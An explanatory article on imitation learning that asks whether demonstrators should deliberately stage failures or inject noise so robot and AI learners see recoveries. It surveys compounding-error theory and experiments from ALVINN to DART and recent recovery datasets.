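# Should humans deliberately stage near-misses so that AI learners see how to recover?

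## Why copying people does not teach recovery

Imitation learning methods train an AI system on recordings of someone who already does a task well. Engineers use them for robot arms, self-driving cars and language models, because showing good behaviour is often much easier than describing it. They noticed early that competent people seldom get into trouble, so the recordings seldom show how to get out of it. A system trained on them may work smoothly until its first slip and then fail. An obvious remedy is for the demonstrator, the person the system copies, to set up a small failure on purpose and then correct it while being recorded.

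Dean Pomerleau, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered that remedy in the early 1990s and rejected it. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned. A camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, fed five intermediate units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour while the network trained to predict the person's current steering direction from the latest image. After about five minutes, the network could drive the road by itself at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

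Because the person drove down the middle of the road, the network never received an image of the road from off-centre, paired with the steering that would bring the van back. When it drove on its own, it would sooner or later stray from the centre, and its training had not shown it how to recover.

*Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) says that Pomerleau first considered having the driver occasionally swerve and steer back, so that the training data would include recoveries. He rejected the idea partly because training paired each image with whatever the driver was doing at that moment. The network would therefore learn to swerve off the road as well as back onto it, unless someone switched learning off by hand during the outward half of each swerve. The driver would also have to swerve in a great many circumstances, which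 would be dangerous in traffic and slow, when the method's appeal was that it took five minutes. Pomerleau instead shifted and rotated the camera images in software, so that the van appeared off-centre when it was not.

The swerve is one of the simplest examples of a staged failure, a failure or near-miss that people set up on purpose to record the recovery. Pomerleau's objections to the swerve still apply.

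### What a cloned policy never sees

Pomerleau's scheme is an early case of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Today's systems are vastly larger, but the objective is much the same. For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the objective as finding the policy that makes the demonstrator's recorded actions most likely. This objective does not measure what happens after the policy acts, so a policy can score very well on the recordings and still fail at the job if they don't cover the situations its own actions lead to.

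Covariate shift is the gap between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts for itself. Sometimes a change in the surroundings causes this gap. Pomerleau once trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on its right. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because it had learned to rely on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

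In imitation learning, the learner also creates the gap itself, which is the harder problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how this happens. The policy acts a little differently from the demonstrator and ends up in a state the demonstrator rarely or never visited. Its predictions are worse there, so its next action is further off and leads to a state even less like the demonstrated ones. Perfect imitation would not entirely fix this, since demonstrations are often imperfect and the learner reproduces their flaws too.

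A near-miss is a situation that will probably end in failure unless someone or something intervenes, but in which failure can still be avoided. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots on long two-armed tasks, distinguishes two ways of responding by where the robot ends up. A recovery segment is the part of a recording that brings the robot back to a familiar situation, one that ordinary demonstrations pass through earlier in the task. A correction segment completes the interrupted step, so that the robot ends up where demonstrations arrive later. When a robot is hanging a shirt and the hanger misses the collar, pulling the gripper and hanger back is recovery, and inserting the hanger again is correction. Recovery undoes progress, so a demonstrator who wants to finish quickly has little reason to show it.

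### How one error becomes many

A small calculation shows what the missing examples cost. Take a task of 100 steps and a learner with a 0.001 chance of error at each step for as long as it stays on the demonstrator's path. Suppose first that it has no idea how to get back, so that every step from the first error onward is also wrong. The chance that it is still on the path at step t is 0.999ᵗ, and the average number of wrong steps per run is

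100 − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 4.9.

If the learner can undo any error in three steps, the average falls to about 100 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.3. The two learners make errors equally often, with at least one error in roughly one run in ten, but an error lasts about 51 steps on average for the first learner and three for the second.

The difference widens as the task gets longer.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps, errors never undone | Wrong steps, errors undone in three steps | Worst case (T²ε) |
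|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 1.2 | 160 |

Doubling the length doubles the damage for the learner that can recover and nearly quadruples it for the learner that cannot. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth as a general bound, which is the source of the last column. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then over T steps the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

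That statement rests on several assumptions. The cost of any one step lies between 0 and 1, so no single catastrophic step can count as much as a thousand others. An action either matches the expert's or does not, with no credit for being close. The term ε describes the policy only in states the expert visits. The bound assumes nothing about the policy's behaviour in other states, so it has to allow for the worst case.

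Ross and Bagnell constructed a task that reaches the worst case, T²ε. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could come entirely from a 10 percent chance of error at the first step. If that error ruins all 100 steps, the expected loss is 10, about twice the figure in the worked example, where errors arrive on average halfway through. The bound is an upper limit and most real tasks fall below it, so it should not be read as a forecast.

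A second theorem in the same paper covers tasks where mistakes are easier to fix. Suppose that after any wrong action the expert could take over and finish at an extra cost of at most u. If the policy's error rate is ε, its extra cost is at most uTε, which gives the 0.3 of the example when u = 3. But here ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. The learner therefore benefits from mistakes being fixable only if it also acts well in the states its mistakes lead to. Learning to do that requires examples from off the expert's path, which ordinary demonstrations do not provide.

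### When no algorithm is enough

The quadratic bound treats an error as either present or absent. But when the action is a number, as in steering a car or moving a robot joint, the learner is always off by a little. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied what happens to these small errors when the learner has only the expert's recordings, cannot experiment, and does not know the dynamics (the rule by which an action changes the state).

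In a stable system the effect of a disturbance shrinks at a steady rate, as when a marble nudged in a bowl settles back to the bottom, but in an unstable one, such as a broom balanced on an open palm, it can grow. If a disturbance grows by 10 percent a step, a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps. A person balancing a broom prevents this with continual small counter-movements. A skilled person keeps the broom so nearly upright that a recording shows very little about how to respond when it tilts.

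Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when the dynamics may be unstable, there are tasks on which the learner's error when it acts exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for every algorithm and every kind of policy that learns from expert recordings alone. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* and make explicit that disturbances die away when the expert is in control. The expert in these tasks can therefore recover, but the recordings do not teach the learner how.

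The proofs share a setup that helps explain this. The learner could be in either of two worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert's actions stabilise its own world but would destabilise the other. However the learner tries to imitate, it risks responding as the wrong expert would, and small errors then compound. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

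So in the unstable case the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion and change the data by adding noise to the demonstrator's actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, plain behaviour cloning works with limited compounding of errors, even where the underlying system is unstable. The theorem holds regardless of where the spread comes from, so deliberate failures are only one of several possible sources.

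These are existence results, so they do not show that every unstable task defeats every cloned policy. Errors can grow exponentially in stable systems too, but there a change of policy can be enough to prevent it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the growth can occur when the policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state. The errors then grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling (a factor of about 130 after 100 steps). In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the resulting errors never accumulated. Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before observing the system again, removes the exponential growth in stable systems.

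They also point out that many robot arms belong in the stable category, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards whatever position the policy outputs. But this applies only to the arm's own position. The controller doesn't put a dropped cup back on the table, and the failures people most want robots to recover from are probably of this kind.

### The case for plain cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derived a much milder bound on the errors of behaviour cloning, which applies most naturally where actions are discrete, such as moves in a game or words in a sentence. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's shortfall in reward after n demonstrations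 is at most of the order of R·log|Π|/n, where R is the total reward at stake and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear in this formula, but if every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length. The bound then grows in proportion to the length, whereas in the older analysis it grew with the square of the length.

This result is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's because the two address different questions. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and work out how the damage spreads. Foster and colleagues work out how much error remains after learning from a given number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more information, and under their assumptions the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in a run stays about the same however long the run is. In the worked example, the error rate of 0.001 per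 step would therefore shrink as the task got longer. The learner in this theory makes mistakes less often, but it has not learned to recover from them, so each one may do just as much damage as before.

The result assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the expert's own, a condition called realizability, and that one set of parameters serves for every step of the task. If the expert's choices vary at random, quadratic growth can return. Realizability is the most doubtful of these assumptions when the expert is a person operating a robot. *Physical AI* notes that demonstrations may contain errors and a mix of operator styles. An operator in the room may also react to something the robot's cameras miss.

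Simchowitz and colleagues add that the argument holds only if the learner matches the expert's action exactly, which a policy with continuous outputs practically never does. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding continuous actions to a finite set of tokens still forces the policy off the expert's path to some extent, and that without strong enough stability those deviations can accumulate without limit.

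In experiments by Foster and colleagues with an Atari game and a simulated walking robot, however, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the task grew longer. The robot's actions are continuous, so there are at least some continuous tasks where the gap does not widen, even if it does in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, letting the learner consult the expert during its own attempts cannot improve on plain cloning in general. They still think the benefits practitioners see from such help are probably real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

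### A language model's own words

Language models belong to the discrete case. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The next token is its action, and its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. During training on human text, the preceding words come from a human author, but in use the model has written more and more of them itself. If the second sentence of an answer contains a false claim, that claim is part of the state from which the model must write the third, much as an off-centre van is part of the state for the next turn of the wheel.

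Ross and colleagues cite a similar worst case constructed by Kääriäinen, in which a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item but must then predict from its own outputs. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 items, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, close to the 4.9 for the driver who never finds the way back. But when Foster and colleagues trained small language models to imitate another model, performance was largely independent of the length of the text, although they call those results more nuanced than their others.

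A car or a robot gripper can back up to where it was a moment ago, but the words a language model has already written stay in its context. The model therefore has to recover by writing more, such as a retraction, a change of course, or a refusal after a bad start. Published prose has few such passages because writers delete their mistakes before anyone reads them.

### How rare recovery is in robot data

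Robot recordings do contain some accidental recovery, because people make mistakes. Hu and colleagues measured how much in DROID, a large dataset of robot manipulation recorded in everyday settings. In a 1 percent sample, 3.68 percent of episodes contained at least one recovery and 16.58 percent contained at least one correction, so at least 79.7 percent contained neither. These counts are generous, because one brief instance is enough for a whole episode to qualify. Corrections appeared in four and a half times as many episodes as recoveries did, which suggests that operators who run into difficulty mostly keep going.

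Benchmarks in simulation have the same bias, partly by design. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a dataset of human recoveries for robot manipulation, was created because most demonstrations in the original LIBERO benchmark begin from standard, undisturbed positions. Collecting more of these demonstrations adds clean successes but not necessarily examples of recovery. On the task of putting a T-shirt on a hanger, earlier systems trained on more than 5,000 human demonstrations succeeded only about 75 percent of the time, which Hu and colleagues blame on the composition of the data. The figure alone cannot prove that, because performance on a hard task may level off for other reasons.

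*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a system for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot does chores. The training demonstrations contained almost no recoveries, and many of the robot's attempts ended after a single failed grasp. The team generated recovery data and collected human corrections, and both improved performance on individual tasks at small scale. But with more training, the base policy closed most of the gap without them, and the team concluded that the extra data had probably been most useful to undertrained models. They lacked the time and compute to try it across all 100 tasks, so we don't know what it would have added at full scale. Still, some failures to recover may be due to too little training, so a fair test of staged failures has to compare a policy trained on them with one fully trained on ordinary data.

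## Setting up a failure and demonstrating the way out

Nearly thirty years after Pomerleau rejected the deliberate swerve, Brandfonbrener, Tu and colleagues built a method around much the same idea in *Visual Backtracking Teleoperation* (2022). A teleoperator (a person controlling a robot arm remotely) recorded demonstrations of the arm lifting a T-shirt off a table. In each one, the operator first failed on purpose, closing the gripper just short of the shirt and beginning to raise the arm. The operator then recovered by opening the gripper and moving back down, and successfully grasped and lifted the shirt.

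This kind of work can begin before there is any policy to test, because the person, not the policy, decides what goes wrong.

### Why the failure and the success should look alike

Pomerleau feared that the network would learn the swerve along with the return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues reduced that risk by giving some recorded actions more weight than others. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings in which every step has a reward. The last step of a successful recording earned 1, and every other step earned −0.01. The system uses these rewards to learn value functions, which estimate how much reward is still to come. V(s) is the estimate for a state s, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in that state. The policy then imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so actions that improved the robot's prospects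 count for more than those that damaged them.

A missed grasp lowers the value of the robot's state even though every recording ends in success, because it delays that success. Suppose the final step earns 1 and each step before it subtracts 0.01. Ignoring discounting (counting later rewards for less), a state with ten steps left before the final one is worth 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. If the gripper misses and 40 steps remain instead, the value falls to 0.6. An accurate value function should therefore drop when the gripper misses the object.

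The value function has to detect the miss from the camera images, and an hour of recordings contains many misleading clues. If the operator records failures and successes separately, a pen may be on the table only during the failures. The value function can then tell the two apart by the pen alone and ignore whether there is any cloth in the gripper. When a failure and a success come from the same recording, they share the pen, the lighting and most of the folds in the shirt, so most of the remaining differences are relevant to the task.

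Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with four 60-minute datasets of robot data. On new recordings, the value function trained on matched failures and successes dropped sharply at the missed grasp. The one trained only on successes gave high values whenever a closed gripper moved upward, whether or not it held a shirt. A third dataset combined 30 minutes of successes with 30 minutes of separately recorded misses and retries. Its value function gave low values to the failures and high values to the successes it had trained on, but this pattern did not hold on new recordings.

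The policies showed similar differences. Behaviour cloning on successes lifted the shirt in 66 percent of trials, and the stronger of two offline algorithms reached 79 percent on the matched recordings. The same algorithm reached 69 percent on successes alone and 64 percent when the failures came from separate recordings. The 13-point gain over cloning is fairly solid given standard errors of three or four points, but the gap between 69 and 64 could be chance. The separately recorded failures brought no visible benefit, so how an operator records a failure may matter as much as whether the data include one.

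Plain behaviour cloning on the matched recordings reached 73 percent, although it gave the deliberate misses the same weight as everything else. A policy that copies a miss also copies the retry, and a miss here wastes only a few seconds, whereas a swerve in traffic could have far worse consequences.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied one short task with one shirt, and they point out that the operator must already know how the task tends to go wrong. Knowing this is easy enough for grasping a shirt, where the usual failure is a near miss.

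### Starting from the failure

An operator can also set up the failed state before starting to record. The recording then contains no mistake to copy, and nobody has to switch learning off partway through, as Pomerleau's driver would have had to.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this approach for four tabletop tasks: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and emptying it, seating a round disk in a groove, and stacking one cube on another. They defined a family of failures for each task. In the sweeping task, for instance, the robot holds the broom and dustpan after a first pass has left rubbish on the table. In the disk task, it holds the disk near the groove but misaligned.

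Someone sets up a failure state, checks that it is valid, steers the robot out of it and resets the hardware. An annotator then marks the frame where the correction ends and ordinary work resumes. Ge and colleagues label everything before that frame as recovery, whether the robot is backing away or continuing the interrupted step.

The team also recorded people fixing the same kinds of failure with their own hands, wearing one camera on the head and one on each wrist. This was about ten times as fast as collecting recoveries with the robot.

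At test time, each policy had 20 trials per task from a normal start and 20 from a staged failure, so each percentage below is based on 80 trials. The robot had five minutes and could retry any number of times, but it could not return to its initial pose and start again.

| Training data for each task | Success from a normal start | Success from a staged failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
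| 50 robot successes, 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same 100 robot recordings, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| The same 100 robot recordings, 300 human recoveries mixed in directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same 100 robot recordings, 300 human recoveries used through the full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

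The policies trained only on successes never got out of a staged failure, while the policy also trained on 50 staged robot recoveries got out in 52.5 percent of trials. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the policy trained with recoveries had 100 robot recordings instead of 50, and the team did not test a policy with 100 robot successes. Such a policy would probably have done better from a normal start, but it seems less likely to have come close to 52.5 percent from the failures, since 50 successes produced no recoveries in 80 trials.

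Without any robot recoveries, human recoveries led to success in only seven of 80 trials. Adding them to the robot recoveries through the full method raised the success rate from 52.5 to 85.0 percent, but not all of that gain came from seeing people recover. Adding 300 ordinary human successes instead raised the rate to 65.0 percent. Replacing those with recoveries, and changing nothing else, produced five more successful trials out of 80, which could be luck. The remaining 11 came from the way the full method uses the human recordings.

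### Corrective intent and the gate

A hand and a gripper move differently, so a robot that copied the hand's motion would often do the wrong thing. Ge and colleagues instead extract what they call corrective intent, a rough measure of how much corrective movement remains and how it will proceed over the next few moments.

To compute it, they take the hand's path over the next 8 percent of the recording, measured from its current position and scaled so that people and robots are comparable. They use a standard technique, the discrete cosine transform, to describe this path as a sum of smooth waves. They keep only the sizes of the four slowest waves, which gives four numbers with no information about direction. Large values mean a big movement lies ahead, such as pulling the brush well clear of the tube, and small values mean the correction is almost over.

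The network learns to predict these four numbers from its observations, using both human and robot recoveries. It learns which way to move and how to handle contact only from the robot's own recordings.

A second prediction, the gate, estimates the probability p that the current scene calls for recovery. It controls how strongly corrective intent affects the robot's action:

adjusted signal = ordinary signal + p × (adjustment computed from corrective intent)

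When p is close to zero, the adjustment vanishes and the robot continues as it would have without it. The annotator's marks are the gate's training labels, and the success recordings provide examples of scenes that need no recovery.

When the team left the adjustment fully on in every state, success from a normal start fell from 80 to 70 percent, and success from staged failures fell from 85 to 70 percent. The first drop is eight trials out of 80, so its true size is uncertain, but it fits with another test, in which the team set the four numbers to zero while the robot was acting. Success from a normal start stayed at 80 percent, while recovery fell to 65 percent. Corrective intent seems to help after something has gone wrong but interfere with the robot's work otherwise.

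With the robot data held fixed, increasing the number of human recoveries from 200 to 800 raised the recovery rate from 75 to 90 percent. Human recordings also looked like a better use of time than extra robot recoveries. The robot got out of 60 percent of the failures with 80 robot recoveries and no human ones, but 85 percent with 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, a combination the team counts as taking the same time to collect. The robot still needs a fair number of examples made with its own body, though. With only 20 robot recoveries, even 600 human ones brought the rate to just 75 percent.

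### Retries that pay off after practice

Deliberate retries can also be valuable when they seem to teach a policy nothing. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, trained two policies to pinch a cube with a multi-fingered robot hand. Both learned from 70 clean demonstrations. One received 40 more clean grasps, while the other received 40 demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed, dropped or knocked the cube before recovering.

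In this comparison, unlike in the tabletop experiment, both policies had the same number of robot demonstrations. After behaviour cloning, the policy that had seen retries did no better than the other. The team then trained each policy further with reinforcement learning in a simulator and tested it again on the real robot. The policy that had seen retries succeeded in every trial, compared with 40 percent for the other.

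The cloned policy turns random noise into an action, so different noise can produce different plausible actions in the same situation. Practice leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller policy to choose the noise. This can make a rare behaviour common, but it cannot add a new one, apart from small adjustments to each action. Yu and colleagues call the set of actions the cloned policy can produce its support. If that set does not include going back for the cube after a miss, practice cannot make this recovery more common. The retry demonstrations add both the recovery and the deliberate misses to the set, but the simulator rewarded only success, so the reward favoured the recovery over the miss.

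Other imperfect data had a similar effect. The team added ten clumsy reaches towards the cube from a side of the workspace that the clean demonstrations had not covered. None of the reaches ended in a grasp. The cloned policy did not improve, but success after practice rose from 30 to 64 percent.

A separate experiment on the same task complicates the comparison. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations also reached 100 percent after practice, whereas the policy with 110 clean demonstrations reached 40 percent. These results are easiest to reconcile if the 100 demonstrations already included some retries.

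Yu and colleagues also found that a policy can forget how to recover once it reliably grasps the object on the first attempt, because it then rarely fails in the simulator. They therefore staged failures during practice as well, moving the object at random intervals after the hand had touched it. Leaving this out lowered real-world success only from 100 to 95 percent, because most trials ended with the first grasp, but the policy recovered less reliably when it did miss. It is easy to overlook this loss when measuring success from normal starts.

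### Deliberate failures in larger collections

Some teams now treat deliberate mistakes as a normal part of data collection. For *ForceLDM* (2026), a system that combines vision with force sensing, the operator deliberately misaligned a USB plug with its port and then corrected the alignment. About 20 to 30 percent of the demonstrations included recoveries of some kind. The work need not take long. On one of the two robots, all 100 demonstrations of USB insertion together lasted about half an hour.

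REBOOT, a 2026 dataset, applies staging on a larger scale. According to a comparison of robot-failure datasets in *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it contains 1,080 failures that people injected on a real robot, each with one recovery, all recorded by a single operator. One person can therefore stage more than a thousand failures. But the comparison also reports that REBOOT has no evaluation on failures kept out of the training data, so its size is little evidence of how well a policy trained on it would cope with a failure that nobody had staged.

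A large number of failed recordings does not always mean that people failed on purpose. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ViFailback, a dataset of 5,202 recordings of a two-armed robot, including 4,545 failures. Human operators produced 4,995 of the recordings and a trained policy produced the other 207. Even if the policy failed every time, a person was controlling the robot in at least 4,338 of the failures.

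That means the operators failed in about 87 percent of their recordings, which would be a remarkable rate for people trying to succeed. The failures also include choosing the wrong object and leaving out a step, which operators seldom do by accident. Many of the failures were therefore probably deliberate. However, Zeng and colleagues do not say so when they describe the collection, and they note that ordinary teleoperation always produces some failures. They could also have kept the failures from a much larger set of attempts.

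ViFailback also differs from the other collections in its purpose, which is to train a model that can supervise a robot. Annotators marked where each run went wrong and drew arrows and other symbols on the video to show what the robot should have done. Zeng and colleagues used these annotations to train a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to diagnose failures and suggest corrections. When this model supervised a separate robot policy, the policy's performance improved by an average of 22.2 percent. A failure staged for this use doesn't need a demonstrated recovery, but it still has to resemble the failures that the model will encounter as a supervisor.

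### How well staged failures match real ones

Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures resemble the robot's own. They argue that a policy's mistakes depend on the policy, so the "contrived" states that a person sets up may not be the ones the robot gets into. They think recording recoveries in advance is unlikely to solve the problem, and they prefer to have a person take over when the running policy goes wrong. They cite the T-shirt experiment as an example of staging, but their own experiments compare takeovers with ordinary demonstrations and with another takeover method, not with staged failures. Evidence for their objection therefore has to come from elsewhere.

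Ge and colleagues drew their test failures from the same families as the training failures, so the 85 percent they report does not settle the question. The exact positions varied, but people had chosen the kinds of problem both times. The result shows that a robot can learn to recover from the kinds of failure that people stage for it. The team limits its findings to related failures on tabletop tasks.

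Trials from a normal start are more informative, because the robot itself causes any trouble it meets in them. All the trials in the T-shirt experiment started this way. The policies trained on deliberate misses did better than those trained on the same amount of clean data, so at least some staged failures were close enough to real ones to be useful. The cube experiment suggests the same, although its policy also practised on its own mistakes in the simulator. For the tabletop tasks, ordinary performance rose from 37.5 to 56.3 percent after 50 staged robot recoveries were added, but extra robot data of any kind might have done that.

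These results suggest that the objection is too strong for simple grasping, where a person can guess the likely failure. A gripper that misses a shirt or a cube usually misses by a little, whoever is controlling it. Far more can go wrong on a task with many steps, so the likely failures are harder to guess.

The failures that policies produce give some idea of how hard it is to stage them in advance. Li and colleagues ran one policy on ten groups of simulated household and study tasks and sorted its failures into seven types. Six would occur to anyone asked to stage a failure: missed grasps, dropped objects, collisions, wrong objects, wrong placements and drawers left open. The seventh is a sustained lack of progress. Few people would think of demonstrating a recovery from that, and it is unclear what they would set up. Even with the familiar types, an operator who knows that a robot drops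 things does not know where the object will land or what position the arm will be in.

An experiment would settle the question if it gave staged failures and natural ones (those the policy produces itself) the same amount of human time. No such experiment appears to exist. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* comes closest, since it uses both approaches.

For selected failures, the team used AI coding agents to write scripts that combined simple actions such as approaching, grasping and rotating. Data from these scripts raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. For setting up a coffee station, the team restored the policy's own failed attempts in the simulator and had a person continue from there, which yielded 70 usable corrections. The results do not show which approach is the better use of an hour, because the tasks differed and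 one approach relied on scripts while the other relied on people.

Li and colleagues have built much of what a proper comparison would need. They restart every policy from the same 384 held-out failures and include a control policy that receives the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. So far they have used this setup only with natural failures. Cloning human recoveries from those failures raised the recovery rate by 29.4 percentage points over the control on the three easier difficulty levels. The same training cut ordinary performance by 30.0 points relative to the original policy. Mixing ordinary demonstrations back in reduced that loss to 16.5 points but also reduced the gain in recovery.

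So training only on failures can do harm, even if they exactly match the policy's own. A comparison that measured only recovery would miss this harm, and a fair one would need to include the same share of ordinary demonstrations with each kind of failure.

People can also restage failures that the policy itself produced, which is straightforward in a simulator. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, the software restored a recorded failure, and a teleoperator worked out a recovery from the current view without being given the actions from a successful run.

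*FLARE* (2026) describes a version that combines recorded failures with human demonstrations. The team first runs its policy and records its failures on video. An AI model that can interpret video identifies when each failure happened, which objects were involved and what skill would undo it. If a coffee pod has jammed in its holder, for example, the two can be placed in a new scene, still jammed in the same way. People then record perhaps 10 to 20 demonstrations of each skill, and software uses them to generate a much larger set.

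This answers Hu and colleagues' objection for failures in which nothing is moving, such as a pod jammed in its holder, because a person can set them up again. A person can hardly recreate the moment when a cup is slipping out of a gripper. And after the policy has learned from one set of failures, it may start making others, which someone would have to find and set up.

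## Disturbing the demonstrator with noise

A person who stages a failure has to guess what will go wrong, whereas noise injection leaves that to chance. While someone operates the machine, software adds a small random disturbance to each command, so the machine doesn't do quite what the person intended. The person sees and corrects the error, and the recording then includes an unplanned recovery.

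Suppose a driver in the middle of the lane holds the wheel straight, and the software adds three degrees to the right. The car drifts 30 centimetres off-centre, and the driver steers two degrees to the left. The training data pairs the centred image with steering straight and the off-centre image with steering two degrees to the left. The disturbance affects where the car goes, and therefore which images the camera records, but each image's label is the command the driver intended.

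Adding noise removes one of Pomerleau's objections to the deliberate swerve. The software causes the swerve, so the driver's own commands show only how to steer back, and nobody has to switch learning off during the swerve.

The learner can be trained on either the commands the demonstrator intended or the disturbed commands, and the choice matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose motor commands range from −1 to 1, with disturbances of about 0.4 per command. Training on the intended commands improved performance, while training on the disturbed ones severely degraded it. With unlimited data, disturbances in opposite directions would cancel out of the labels, but no demonstrator can provide that much.

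### Matching the noise to the learner's errors

Someone still has to decide how strong the noise should be and which parts of the command it should affect most. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed an algorithm, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), that makes the noise resemble the trained robot's errors, so that the demonstrator has to recover from the situations the robot will later get into.

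They start from a bound on covariate shift. Suppose the learner's error at each step lies between 0 and 1. They measure the shift as the difference between the learner's total error when it acts for itself and its total error on the noisy demonstrations. Over T steps,

covariate shift ≤ T × √(D/2).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of the learner's runs with that of the disturbed demonstrator's runs, and it is zero if the two are identical.

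Without noise, a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation has zero probability of doing anything else, so D is infinite and the bound is useless as soon as the learner does something different. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise gives every command some probability, so D is finite. The formal proof that DART has a better bound than behaviour cloning rests on this difference, so it holds for any amount of Gaussian noise, including far too much. The two totals can never differ by more than T, so the bound is informative only when D is below 2. The bound is a good reason to look for noise that makes D small, but it is a weak guarantee.

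The best noise depends on the finished robot, which does not exist until someone has collected the data. DART gets around this by alternating between collection and training:

1. The demonstrator records some runs with the current noise.
2. A policy trains on all the runs recorded so far.
3. The software compares the policy's commands with the demonstrator's intended commands and computes the covariance of the errors. This is a matrix that gives the average squared error in each part of the command and how errors in different parts vary together.
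4. The software scales this matrix to match the total error expected of the finished robot, and uses the result as the noise for the next runs.

If Σ̂ is the estimated error covariance, the new noise covariance is

Σ = α / (T × tr Σ̂) × Σ̂,

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and α is the expected total squared error over a run.

Suppose a command has two parts, sideways and forward movement, whose errors are unrelated. If the average squared error is 0.04 sideways and 0.01 forward, then Σ̂ = diag(0.04, 0.01), and the squared errors over a 50-step run total 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. If the designers expect a total of 5 from the finished robot, they scale Σ̂ by 5/2.5 = 2, which gives a noise covariance of diag(0.08, 0.02). Taking square roots, a typical disturbance is about 0.28 sideways and 0.14 forward, the same 2:1 ratio as the policy's errors.

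The target is larger than the measured error because the software measures error on the demonstrator's path, where the policy usually performs best. But α is a guess that nobody can check until the robot has been trained and tested.

### Walking, grasping and making a bed

Laskey and colleagues first tried DART on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling, from a one-legged hopper with three motor commands to a humanoid with 17. The demonstrator was a neural network already trained to do this. On all four robots, DART matched DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator labels situations that the learner itself gets into, while behaviour cloning did worse on two. During data collection on the humanoid, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5 percent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 percent less than the demonstrator.

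Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, performed badly, probably because it was too strong. Its variance was 1 for each motor command, for a total of 3 to 17 depending on the robot. The team also tested random noise covariances scaled to different totals. Those with a total of 0.5 did about as well as DART, while much smaller or larger totals could do drastically worse. On these robots, the amount of noise seems to have mattered more than its direction.

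A neural network does not get tired or confused by the noise, so the team also tested DART with people. Four supervisors with a background in robotics taught a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing aside boxes and other bottles. Each supervisor recorded 10 clean demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise scaled to three times the measured error, and noise scaled to six times. The team trained each policy on 40 demonstrations and tested it from 20 starting arrangements.

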